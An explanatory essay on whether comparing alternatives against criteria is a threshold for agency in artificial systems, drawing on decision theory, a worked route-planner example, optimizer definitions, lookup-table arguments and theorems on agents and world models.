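# Is weighing many alternatives against criteria a threshold for agency in artificial systems?

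## What does it mean for a program to weigh alternatives against criteria?

In the broad sense common to philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that acts rather than merely moves or changes. People are the standard example. Whether a thermostat, a chess program or a language model is also an agent depends on what acting requires, which writers in these fields dispute. Some accounts appeal to choice and hold that an agent represents several things it could do, rates them by some standard and does the one that rates best. On these accounts, a system becomes an agent when it starts to weigh alternatives, so agency would have a threshold that only some machines pass.

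The vocabulary for describing such a choice comes from decision theory, the study of how a chooser's beliefs and values bear on what it should do. Decision theorists developed this vocabulary for choosers whose agency nobody doubts. Bradley, in *Decision Problems*, a chapter of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, introduces agents as entities with the resources to represent, evaluate and change the world around them. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, use the word for an entity capable of deliberation and action. Both definitions assume agency, so being able to draw up a decision table for a program does not make it an agent. The terms are still the most exact ones available for describing how a program compares courses of action.

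### A route planner with three roads

Suppose a self-driving car's route planner has to get a passenger from home to a railway station one morning. Its map shows three roads: a motorway, a ring road and a back road through the villages. Traffic may be light or heavy. The planner has no live traffic feed, only past records, in which traffic was heavy on half of such mornings.

Each road is an option, an action or plan the system could take. Bradley adds that a chooser must be as capable of forgoing an option as of performing it. The two traffic conditions are states of the world, ways things might be that the chooser does not control. An option and a state together determine the outcome, here the length of the trip. The planner also needs a criterion, a way of scoring options or their outcomes as better or worse. A criterion that assigns each outcome a numerical value is a utility function.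 A simple one for a passenger in a hurry subtracts one point per minute, so a 20-minute trip scores −20 and an hour-long trip scores −60.

| Option | Light traffic (probability 0.5) | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 minutes (−20) | 60 minutes (−60) | −40 |
| Ring road | 30 minutes (−30) | 40 minutes (−40) | −35 |
| Back road | 38 minutes (−38) | 38 minutes (−38) | −38 |

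The last column comes from the expected-utility formula. For an option *a*, one multiplies the utility of its outcome in each state *s* by the probability of that state, and adds the products:

EU(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

For the motorway this gives 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × (−60) = −40. The ring road comes to −35 and the back road to −38, so the planner takes the ring road. The ring road is not the best choice in either state, since the motorway is ten minutes faster in light traffic and the back road is two minutes faster in heavy traffic. The planner chooses it only because the state of the traffic is uncertain. If the chance of heavy traffic falls below one third, the motorway has the highest expected utility, and if it rises above four fifths, the back road does.

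The program does this in a short loop. For each of the three roads, the planner looks up the travel time under each traffic condition, applies the formula and stores the result. It then compares the three results and sends the best road to the steering system. The map and travel times are its world model, an internal representation from which a system predicts what an action would lead to. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, describe human deliberation in the same way. A person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus copies her picture of the world for each action, models herself performing that action in it, and assigns probabilities and utilities to the outcomes. If getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise +5, walking in the rain is worth −5. With a 0.8 chance of rain, walking scores 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should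 take the bus if it scores higher. They call the formula an idealisation, since people seldom calculate this precisely and do not always pick the best option.

The table's two columns are a simplification too, since a real morning can also bring rain, roadworks and accidents. Bradley describes a trade-off in choosing what to include. A table with too few features may leave out something the right decision depends on, while one with too many takes more time and effort than the decision is worth. In his example, the decision whether to carry an umbrella depends on the chance of rain but not on the chance of a dust storm on Mars.

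### How the criterion changes the choice

The same roads and probabilities can yield a different choice under a different criterion. Suppose the passenger has to catch a train that leaves in 39 minutes and cares about nothing else. Catching the train scores 1 and missing it scores 0. The motorway and the ring road each get there in time only when traffic is light, so each has an expected utility of 0.5. The back road always gets there in time, so its expected utility is 1 and a planner with this criterion chooses it.

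A standard classification of artificial agents, by Russell and Norvig, separates pass-or-fail criteria from graded ones. Adlam and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a robot taxi. A goal-based taxi compares routes until it finds one that reaches the destination by a certain time. A utility-based taxi scores routes on time, cost and comfort and takes the one with the best overall trade-off. Both taxis can compare several routes, so a pass-or-fail criterion is enough for weighing alternatives.

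Weighing also does not require probabilities. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists expected value as one rule among several. Another is the max-min rule, under which the chooser picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst cases for the three roads are 60, 40 and 38 minutes, so a max-min planner would again take the back road.

Under the expected-utility rule, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Take the original planner and suppose that an hour on the road is only slightly worse for the passenger than 40 minutes, so that it scores −45 instead of −60. The outcomes are still ranked in the same order, with 20 minutes best and 60 minutes worst, but the motorway's expected utility rises to −32.5, and it now beats the ring road. Briggs gives a similar example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative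 Theories of Rational Choice*. Two sets of utilities rank "free and dry", "dry but encumbered" and "wet" in the same order, yet with a 0.6 chance of rain, one set favours taking an umbrella and the other favours leaving it. Changing only the scale, by adding 100 to every score or doubling them all, would not affect the planner's choice.

### Two meanings of "state"

The layout of the table comes from Leonard Savage, who in 1954 separated states, outcomes and acts. In his theory, states are features of the world that the chooser does not control and may be uncertain about. An act is a function from states to outcomes, so taking the motorway is the rule that assigns 20 minutes to light traffic and 60 minutes to heavy traffic.

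Many writers also use "state" to mean a reachable state, a condition of the world that a system can bring about by some action of its own. Simon speaks of the possible future states of affairs resulting from a choice, and his chess example concerns the positions that White might reach by the thirtieth move. For the route planner, "the car is at the station at twenty to nine" is a reachable state, while "heavy traffic" is a state of the world.

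Whether a fact is a state of the world or a consequence of action can depend on who is choosing. Bradley, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, gives the example of rain, which is a possible state of the world for a farmer and a consequence of action for a shaman with a rain dance. Similarly, a single car can't control the traffic it meets, but a city authority that runs the signals and closes lanes can turn heavy traffic into light. A navigation service that steers thousands of cars falls in between, because traffic on the ring road then depends partly on its own recommendations. Savage's theory does not allow for this, because it requires states to be causally and probabilistically independent of the act. Jeffrey's version of decision theory drops the requirement and treats an action as something that can change the probabilities of states.

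Confusing the two meanings distorts any count of alternatives. A car can end up parked in any of several thousand streets, and each is a reachable state. That number depends on the car and the road network, so it is the same whether the planner is running or switched off, and it does not measure how many plans the planner has compared. Adding columns to the table does not add alternatives. A planner that distinguished ten traffic conditions instead of two would do more arithmetic for each road but would still choose among three roads.

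### From a decision rule to a definition of an agent

In 2009 Anna Salamon, a researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, called programs like the route planner "could/would/should algorithms". Such a program has a list of actions it "could" take, an estimate of the payoff that "would" follow from each, and a step that searches the estimates for the action it "should" take, the one with the highest estimate, and executes it. In the route planner, the actions are the three roads, the estimates are the scores −40, −35 and −38, and the chosen action is taking the ring road.

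Her definition doesn't require the estimates to be accurate. As she noted, one can build such an algorithm around any made-up list of actions and payoffs. A planner that gave the highest payoff to whichever road comes first in the alphabet would qualify. Explaining why comparison is useful therefore also requires explaining where the estimates come from and how well they predict the results of acting.

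Salamon thought that humans, some animals and many programs, such as those that play games or draw up schedules, have roughly this structure. Evolution, rivers and thermostats also change the world, but she held that they contain no explicit model of what they could do and what would follow. She was asking whether a designer should build an artificial agent this way. She did not make the structure a test of agency, and she allowed for powerful agents that take useful actions without listing alternatives. Part of her puzzle was that a deterministic program will take only one of the actions on its list, which makes it unclear what its estimates for the others are about.

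A definition offered in reply to her series did turn the structure into a test for agency. It defines an agent as an algorithm that, for a given input, evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. Only a subclass, the "consequentialist" agents, evaluates outputs by their predicted consequences. A planner that ranked roads by a stored star rating, without using travel times, would therefore count as an agent but not as a consequentialist one. The definition also implies that one has to look inside a system to classify it. A planet does not count as an agent because it follows its orbit without any computation that evaluates other orbits.

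Adlam and colleagues require more than either of these. They say an agent must be able to build a world model, use it to predict the probable results of each of several actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. The star-rating planner fails the first two conditions because it predicts nothing.

The definitions also differ on the last step, acting on the result. Suppose the same planner runs the same calculation on a phone and displays the ring road to a human driver, who is free to ignore it. Under the definition in the reply, the planner is still an agent, because the recommended route is its output. Under Salamon's definition, whether it is an agent depends on how we describe the actions on its list. The phone cannot execute actions such as "drive the motorway", but if the actions are "display the motorway" and so on, it executes the best one every time.

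### Three ways to count the options

The number of options a planner has depends on which options are counted. In 1955, Simon distinguished all the alternatives open to an organism from the subset that it "considers" or "perceives", and held that a model of choice needs both. Physical limits help determine the larger set; an animal's top speed, for instance, rules out some courses of action. Simon's subset does not distinguish between the options that a program represents and the options that it scores, though the two can differ.

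Suppose that five roads lead from the house to the station, but two of them, a newly opened bypass and a farm track, are missing from the planner's map. Five options are then *available* and three are *represented*. The number *evaluated* depends on the procedure. The loop described above evaluates all three. A planner designed to save computation might instead stop at the first road with an expected time under 36 minutes. It scores the motorway at 40 minutes and rejects it, then scores the ring road at 35 and accepts it, so it never scores the back road. This planner evaluates only two options but chooses the same road as the loop.

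If the ring road came first on the list, the planner that takes the first acceptable road would stop there, having checked one option against a standard without comparing it with any other. Simon saw this as a common human procedure. In one of his examples, a house seller receives offers one at a time and takes the first that reaches an acceptable price. In this case the planner has not weighed alternatives, in the sense of scoring two or more options and acting on the comparison, even though it holds three roads in memory and drives to the station by the best of them. Someone watching it drive could not tell whether it had compared the roads.

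The number of alternatives examined can be far smaller than the number available. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Using a procedure that looks for clearly winning positions and works towards them, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried. The estimate is rough and rests on only those two positions, but the gap is about 22 orders of magnitude, so it would remain large even if the estimate were far off.

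A mathematical representation can also contain options that nobody could take. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The route planner's table has five different outcomes (20, 30, 38, 40 and 60 minutes) and two states, which makes 5² = 25 assignments. Only three of them are roads on the map. Another is a fictional road that takes 20 minutes in any traffic. Steele and Stefánsson consider such impossible acts a problem for the theory, since it is hard to see why a rational chooser should have preferences about them. The formalism requires all 25 assignments, but it would be a mistake to say that the planner weighed 25 alternatives.

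### Four versions of the threshold claim

The claim that agency begins with the weighing of alternatives has at least four versions. In the mildest, comparing at least two options is necessary for agency. Adlam and colleagues hold a version of this, with the further conditions about world models and reliable performance. A single clear case of an agent that acts without comparing anything would refute it. The route planner does compare options, so it is not a counterexample, but meeting a necessary condition does not make it an agent.

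A more demanding version requires *many* options. Richard Ngo, for example, says an agent should consider a wide range of plans. This requirement entails the milder one, that an agent must compare at least two options, but is not entailed by it. The three roads that satisfied the milder requirement would presumably be too few here. A defender of this version has to explain how many options are enough, why the number matters, and whether it counts options represented or options evaluated. It cannot count options that are merely available, because a parked car with no planner has many of those.

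Another version of the claim is that comparing alternatives is sufficient for agency. The definition offered in reply to Salamon implies this. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, rejected it, using a real route planner as a counterexample. In a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reproduces, he describes how Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. He concludes that it "is not an agent", because it produces information for a user to act on or discard. Someone who agrees with him can still believe that comparison is necessary for agency, since refuting that would take a different kind of example, an agent that doesn't compare alternatives.

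The fourth version claims only that comparison marks a change that matters for some stated purpose, not that it marks the one correct boundary. An engineer might want to know whether the planner will use a new bypass as soon as someone adds it to the map, and a court might want to know whether a system had a safer option in its list when it caused an accident. Adlam and colleagues are close to this position, although they speak of necessary conditions. They say that different fields may need different concepts of agency, and they chose theirs because they wanted to study everyday human deliberation. The usual counterexamples would not refute this kind of claim. To reject it, one would have to show that systems that compare behave like systems that do not, in the respect that matters. Comparison may well matter for the engineer's purpose and not for the court's, but neither result would settle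 whether it is necessary or sufficient for agency in general.

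## Must an agent compare alternatives at all?

On the mildest version of the threshold claim, a system that never compares two options is not an agent. Critics usually point to things that pursue a goal by reacting to what happens, such as plants and guided missiles. Defenders can deny that such things are agents, or argue that the comparing happened beforehand, through design, training or natural selection.

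### The case for comparison

Adlam and colleagues say agency requires a world model, the evaluation of alternatives and reliable action. The model must include the agent's own place in the world, so a weather forecast alone would not be enough for someone choosing between walking and the bus. The need to evaluate alternatives makes comparison necessary, because the agent has to predict the results of actions it will not take. The agent must also act reliably on these predictions. It may choose with some randomness, but a system that predicted carefully and then acted entirely at random would not qualify.

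Other writers use "agent" more loosely. The biologist Michael Levin counts some memories as agents, because a traumatic memory can maintain itself in the brain despite a person's attempts to suppress it. Russell and Norvig count a thermostat as a "simple reflex agent", which applies fixed rules to what it currently senses. They call a robot vacuum cleaner that tracks where it has been a "model-based reflex agent", which is more complex but still evaluates no alternatives. Adlam and colleagues focus on human deliberation, which quantum theories of mind and free will also try to explain, and they do not call these looser usages mistaken.

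They draw support from philosophy and psychology too. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that responsible agents must be able to recognise and respond to reasons, and Robert Kane gives a central role to evaluating alternatives. In psychology, Kulakova and colleagues measured people's sense of agency and found it strongest when participants had alternative actions leading to distinct outcomes. But that result concerns how much in control people feel. Participants were still agents when their sense of agency weakened, so the finding does not show that agency disappears when there is nothing to choose between.

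They argue that deliberating requires copying the model for each action, but quantum theory's no-cloning theorem forbids perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. They conclude that a purely quantum system cannot deliberate.

Adlam and colleagues simulated a circuit that tests two operations on copies of an unknown quantum state, flipping it and leaving it alone, and then tries to apply whichever brings the state closer to a target. A simpler circuit tests only the flip and leaves the state alone if the test fails. With perfect copies, both circuits achieved an average fidelity (closeness to the target, where 1 is perfect) of two thirds. Neither is reliable enough to be a full agent in their sense, but they call the simpler one a "proto-agent" for a separate reason, that it does not deliberate on at least two choices. The label therefore depends on how many options the circuit tests, even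 though testing the second option did not improve the average result.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also uses comparison to explain why most people would not call a thermostat a true agent. A thermostat has no internal dynamics for evaluating or acting on alternative possibilities, so it "merely reacts". This common intuition is weak evidence that agency requires comparison. A thermostat also has only one sensor, one possible action and a target that someone else sets, and any of these could explain why people hesitate to call it an agent.

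### What the bottle cap shows

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) also look for comparison inside the system, but they define "optimizer" rather than "agent" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. A program that searches through routes to a station meets this definition. So does the training algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights, which few people would call an agent.

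Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle, and one could describe it as maximising the amount of water that stays there, but it runs no search. The person who designed the cap did the searching, by looking through possible tools for one that would hold water. The example is meant to show that we can't infer how a thing works from what it achieves. They add that anyone willing to infer an objective from behaviour can find one for any object. A brick, for instance, perfectly achieves the objective of doing whatever that brick does.

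The bottle cap shows that producing a good result is not enough to make something an optimizer, but it cannot show that the missing requirement is search, because the cap also has no sensors, no moving parts and no way to respond to change. A better test would be something that senses changes and corrects for them but does not search. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a close case, plants, which in their view do not try to achieve anything and only follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Human brains do run searches, which lets people do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers.

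Hubinger and his colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter. They assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. In a 2021 interview for AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Hubinger said that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and described his group's definition as one of several, and a very mechanistic one.

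### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that this definition covers only one of two things people mean by optimization. A selection process can try out many candidates, score them and output the one it chooses. His standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a candidate (say, a set of weights for a neural network), scores it, and then tries another. Poor candidates do no harm, since only the final output matters. A control process steers along a single path by responding to feedback. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten trajectories and keep the best. It has one flight, and each correction changes what it can do next.

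In a selection process, the alternatives are explicit, so an observer can compare the output with a candidate picked at random. In a control process, the alternatives are paths the system might have taken but didn't, and someone has to decide which ones to count.

Demski then uses a series of cases to ask when a control process becomes an agent. The bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting the temperature. It compares the room's temperature with a standard, the temperature set on the dial, but it assigns no score to either of its options, turning the heating on or off.

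He describes plants as very complex thermostats. No part of a plant seems to represent a target, yet he considers plants "relatively agentic" because they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. *Feedback is central to agency* makes the same point about trees. A tree grows less in shaded places, regrows a severed limb, and changes its root structure when its water source shifts. As far as anyone knows, it does all this without an internal search.

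The guided missile is a harder case for the view that agents must compare alternatives, because it may have a simple world model that it uses to track the target's location. Demski thinks it probably steers by formula rather than by search, though he is unsure how real missiles work. Suppose the formula turns the missile four times as fast as the direction to the target is rotating. If that direction rotates by two degrees per second, the missile turns by eight degrees per second, and the formula produces that rate without evaluating any of the other possible rates. Such a missile would have a world model and an objective without weighing alternatives.

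A chess program is also a controller, because every move in a real game counts. But it chooses each move by search, evaluating a great many moves before playing one, so it has a selection process inside a control process. Demski agrees that such a controller is clearly agent-like, but he thinks that things become agent-like somewhere before this stage. He bases this on his judgement of the examples, not on a definition. Someone who sides with Adlam and colleagues could accept the whole series and answer that plants and missiles resemble agents without being agents. Demski cares about the earlier cases because a system could steer powerfully towards a harmful outcome without any search inside it, and a definition that covers only searchers would leave that system out.

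Demski also doubts that the distinction between selection and control is clean. Perfect feedback on each candidate does not set selection apart, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller, and chess programs search with only approximate evaluations of positions. It also doesn't work to say that only the final output matters in selection while every step counts in control, because natural selection seems to work as it goes along and yet is plainly a kind of selection. Demski ends by suggesting that the two words may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. A chess program can be treated as a controller when asking whether it will beat its opponent, and as a selector when asking how it finds its moves. If so, calling something a controller does not settle whether it compares options, and one has to look inside it to find out.

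*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related view, that animal brains evolved to regulate behaviour under feedback and that prediction is one of many faculties that help them do this. On this view, the parts of the brain that predict are not separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process sensations. What brains evolved to do does not settle what agency requires, but it does make animals in general look less like the agents in Adlam and colleagues' model, which first build a model, then evaluate and finally act.

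### A definition of agency that does not mention options

The strongest rival accounts define agency by features other than comparing alternatives. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency. An agent must define its own individuality, as a bacterium does by producing and repairing the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment, as a swimming bacterium is, unlike a leaf in the wind. It must also regulate this activity according to norms, which for a bacterium come from the conditions it needs to stay alive.

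None of these conditions requires the system to represent two options. A bacterium looking for sugar swims more or less straight while the concentration rises, and turns in a random new direction more often when the concentration falls. It detects the change, but it does not compare directions before setting off.

This account sets a different requirement from the one in Adlam and colleagues, not just a lower one. A chess program compares many moves and plays the best it can find, but it fails Barandiaran's conditions because it does not produce its own boundary and nothing it does on the board keeps it in existence. A bacterium meets those conditions but fails the test of comparison. Someone who thinks agency requires comparison can object that Barandiaran and his colleagues have defined something closer to life than to agency. Barandiaran and his colleagues could reply that a chess program's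 goal belongs to its programmers, however many moves it evaluates.

### When steering is enough

Richard Ngo, who wants agents to consider a wide range of plans, uses Demski's distinction in *On Goal-Models* (2026) to explain when a system needs to compare plans. He proposes that an intelligent agent's goals are often "goal-models" rather than utility functions. A goal-model represents how the agent wants the world to be, in the same form as a world model represents how the world is. A utility function can score any outcome, but usually on a few simple features. A goal-model is more detailed but gives guidance only near the goal. For example, an architect can tell which change would bring a cathedral closer to the one she has in mind, but she may have no answer when asked whether she would prefer a 60 per cent chance of one cathedral to a 40 per cent chance of another.

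An agent that is near its goal only needs to steer. A rocket that has locked on to its target checks whether it is on course and corrects its path, without calculating how bad it would be to miss to the left or to the right. Ngo thinks a chief executive who keeps a company on a steady upward path can be seen in the same way. A high-school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to have a path to stay on, and has to choose between plans according to how likely each is to succeed. Similarly, a musician steers while performing, but had to select the piece, the instrument and the career.

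On this account, whether a system must compare alternatives depends on its goal and how far it is from that goal. A system that only ever pursued nearby goals would not need to. One reader of *On Goal-Models* objected that the student's choice of career is still control in Demski's sense, since the student gets only one career. The reader's example of true selection was a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs each for a coach and keeps the one the coach likes best. The objection depends on whether trying out a plan in the imagination counts as trying it out. It does not affect the threshold claim, because a student who estimates the chances of three plans and pursues the most promising has weighed alternatives, whether the process is called selection or control.

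Ngo then suggests that even this selection may serve a further control process, in which people have pictures of themselves, such as "I'm successful", and select the plans that keep those pictures true. He presents this as abstract musing and offers no experiments, but it raises a general difficulty for the claim that comparison is necessary. Comparing options is itself something an agent does, so if everything an agent did had to result from a comparison, it would first have to compare ways of comparing, and so on without end. The claim is more plausible if it requires an agent to be *able* to compare, as Adlam and colleagues do, and allows that many of its actions happen without comparison.

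### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block thought such a machine could converse as well as an intelligent person and still be no more intelligent than a toaster. He was arguing against defining intelligence by behaviour, but his example also works against defining agency by behaviour.

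A delivery robot could act from a lookup table, a stored list that gives an action for every input. If the listed action is always the best one, the robot behaves exactly like one that evaluates every option perfectly, but it compares no options when it acts. If the robot with the table is an agent, then comparison isn't necessary for agency. If it isn't, then agency depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on what the behaviour is.

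The usual first reply is that the table would be too large. If the robot has 40 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the door is open and whether the battery is low, the table needs 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 1.1 trillion. At one byte per entry, this would fit on a large hard disk. With 80 inputs, the table needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ entries, which would take more than a trillion times as much storage. Inputs also accumulate if the best action depends on what happened earlier. A robot that reads four yes-or-no sensors every second has 40 inputs after ten seconds and 80 after twenty.

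Adlam and colleagues make this argument about the walk to campus. A table would need an entry for every variation in the weather, the buses, the timing and the traveller's goals. If a situation or goal were not in the table, the system could at best interpolate from entries that look similar. They conclude that a system that succeeds across many environments must contain something that predicts the outcome of each action, and must keep modelling as it acts.

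The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because tables and modelling are not the only possibilities. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, gives the example of mazes without loops. The rule "stay against the left wall" leads out of any such maze, however large. The rule fits in one line and needs no table, prediction or comparison of routes. Adlam and colleagues could fairly answer that the rule works only because all these mazes share a convenient structure, and that it doesn't help someone who wants the shortest route. This reply would show only that comparison is useful in varied environments, which is a weaker claim than that every agent compares.

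One can also object to the size argument that Block's machine is logically possible, even though it is far too large to build. A claim about what agency *is* should apply to every possible system, including ones nobody will ever build. The table's size matters much more for a practical claim, such as that any capable robot an engineer is likely to meet will not run on a table alone.

Defenders of comparison have a better argument, which concerns where the table's entries came from. A trillion correct entries would not arise by accident, so somebody, or some process, had to work out the best action for each input, presumably by comparing it with others. The table stores the results. The same can be said of a good heuristic. Evolution selected among many plants, a designer considered many bottle caps, and a training algorithm scored many settings of a network's weights. Block likewise credited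 his machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers.

This reply changes the claim. If an earlier comparison by someone else is enough, the bottle cap meets the requirement too. If the comparison has to happen inside the system, the table does not meet it, even though somebody once compared the options. A middle position would require the system itself to have compared the options at some time. A robot might evaluate all its options overnight, store the results and only look them up the next day, much as a person who once compared several routes to work now takes the best one out of habit. Both can still compare options when something changes, so they meet the requirement if the ability to compare is enough.

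Whether it pays to compare in advance or at the moment of acting depends on how varied the situations are. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit cuts the set of candidates in half. Training can apply *P* bits in total, and the system has to cope with *N* situations that each call for a completely different policy. Giving the system the ability to apply *x* bits of search on the spot uses up *f*(*x*) bits of the training budget, and the rest goes into tuning its behaviour for the *N* situations. The best amount of search is the value of *x* that maximises

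(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, each bit of search uses up 50 bits of training, and the system can manage at most 10 bits of search. With 10 situations, a system that does no searching gets 100 bits of tuning for each, while one that searches as much as it can gets 50 bits of tuning and 10 of search, for a total of 60. With 100 situations, the totals are 10 bits without search and 15 with it. Search gives the higher total once there are more than 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifying assumptions. The model explains why evolution might leave plants with fixed heuristics and give some animals the ability to compare, but it gives no reason to call only the animals agents.

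### Why a world model is not yet a comparison

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) mathematically proved one part of the argument from complexity. They showed that any system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals has a model of its environment encoded in its policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does.

The proof covers environments with a finite number of reachable states and at least two actions, in which each action has fixed probabilities of leading from one state to another. The agent can get from any state to any other and observes everything. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the workshop and then pressing a switch, or an either-or choice between sequences. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent counts as general if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance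 of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. This definition sets only a standard of competence and does not require the agent to compare options.

Let *P* be the true probability that a given action leads from one particular state to another. Someone who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

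When a transition's true probability is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible (δ = 0), goals of depth 51 guarantee an estimate within 0.1, and goals of depth 5,001 guarantee one within 0.01. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success needs goals of depth 501 to guarantee an estimate within 0.1. Even a poor agent therefore encodes an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals.

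The proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and a robot can succeed in two ways. It can press button A first and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or press button B first and then have it open more than *k* times. B is the better choice if *k* is 5, and A is better if *k* is 80. A robot that always makes the better choice switches from B to A at about *k* = 30. Someone who had never seen the door could estimate how often it opens by watching which button the robot presses for different values of *k*.

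The same example shows that an agent can have a world model without comparing alternatives. The robot could follow the stored rule "press A if *k* is at least 30, otherwise press B". The number 30 encodes how the door behaves, but the robot never scores the two buttons. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem holds for any agent architecture, so it would apply to a giant lookup table that performed well enough. Adlam and colleagues cite it as evidence that a network trained on data from a structured environment must "in effect" be employing a causal world model, but the theorem doesn't establish that the network employs the model it encodes.

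Short-sighted agents don't even need the encoded model. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from its policy. World models become necessary only when goals take several steps.

The main result does not seem to depend on its strictest assumptions. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's performance condition. The model they recovered was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one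 half, and to environments that agents observe only in part. It also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumes. The theorem therefore still applies to agents that randomise within this limit, but the extended result still concerns the information in a policy, not how the agent arrives at its actions.

### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

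Nobody has yet proved the stronger claim that good performance requires comparison itself. *Agent structure problem* describes the idea as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant raised the question within the small field of agent foundations in a short 2019 post, and John Wentworth made it better known there with *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Wentworth also offered a bounty for progress.

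Altair's version is the most detailed. He defines agent-like behaviour as steering towards a specific outcome in a wide range of environments. He defines agent-like structure as having three parts: a world model that updates on observations, a planning module that identifies candidate actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values that selects among those outcomes. A system with this structure weighs alternatives in the full sense. Altair proposes taking a large class of policies, running each in every environment, discarding those that perform badly, and asking how much agent-like structure the remaining policies must have.

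Some policies that perform well may not compare alternatives at all. The test environments have to be diverse, because a simple rule such as following the left wall can pass if they are too alike. Lookup tables are harder to exclude, because every policy that performs well could have a table that behaves identically. Altair suggests excluding them by limiting how long a policy's description may be.

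*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how strict such a limit has to be. A table with *m* entries, all different, needs at least *m* × log₂ *m* bits, however well it is compressed. A million tested inputs and their outputs make two million entries, which need about 42 million bits, or roughly five megabytes. If a shorter program gives the right output for all million inputs, it cannot be just a table. The figure is lower if many inputs share the same output, as they would for a robot with only a few actions. A program that is not just a table may still compare nothing, since the wall-following rule is even shorter and makes no comparisons. Many real programs also combine calculation with lookup. For example, a program can calculate the last digit of any whole number and then look up that digit's square in a table of ten entries.

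Altair would like a theorem that gives the least amount of agent-like structure a policy must contain, given its size, its performance and how long it has run. He and a team of six worked on the question in early 2024 and did not find one. He says there is not yet even a proper conjecture, because key terms, including "structure", still lack definitions. He expects some version of the idea to be true, but allows that a whole class of policies might perform perfectly with no agent-like structure. He says he would find a disproof equally exciting.

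Even a successful theorem would support the necessity of comparison only for systems that perform very well in diverse environments and are too small to store the answers. It would not show that a tree or a thermostat must compare options to do what it does. One could also weaken the conjecture to allow the agent-like structure to lie in whatever produced the policy. A giant lookup table would then not be a counterexample if filling it in required something with the right structure, but the theorem would no longer imply that the table itself compares anything.

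The difference between the two designs can still matter in practice. A discussion of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describes two hypothetical AI systems that perform equally well in training, one by computing the best strategy and the other by looking it up. They behave the same way until they receive an input that isn't in the table.

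## In what sense does a deterministic program have more than one option?

Saying that an agent weighs alternatives assumes that it has some. But most programs are deterministic, meaning that they produce the same output whenever their code, stored data and inputs are the same. The route planner takes the ring road every morning when the chance of heavy traffic, estimated from its records, is one half. It never takes the motorway on those mornings, so it is unclear in what sense the motorway was one of its options.

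Salamon turned this into a puzzle about could/would/should algorithms in general. They are common, which suggests that the design is useful. Yet the program is a physical system that goes through a single sequence of movements, some of which we call "examining alternatives" and others "acting". When the planner estimates how long the motorway would take, it is therefore calculating what would follow from something that cannot happen. Many people find the design's usefulness unsurprising because they mistakenly imagine that the program could really take either option and that careful thought helps it take the better one.

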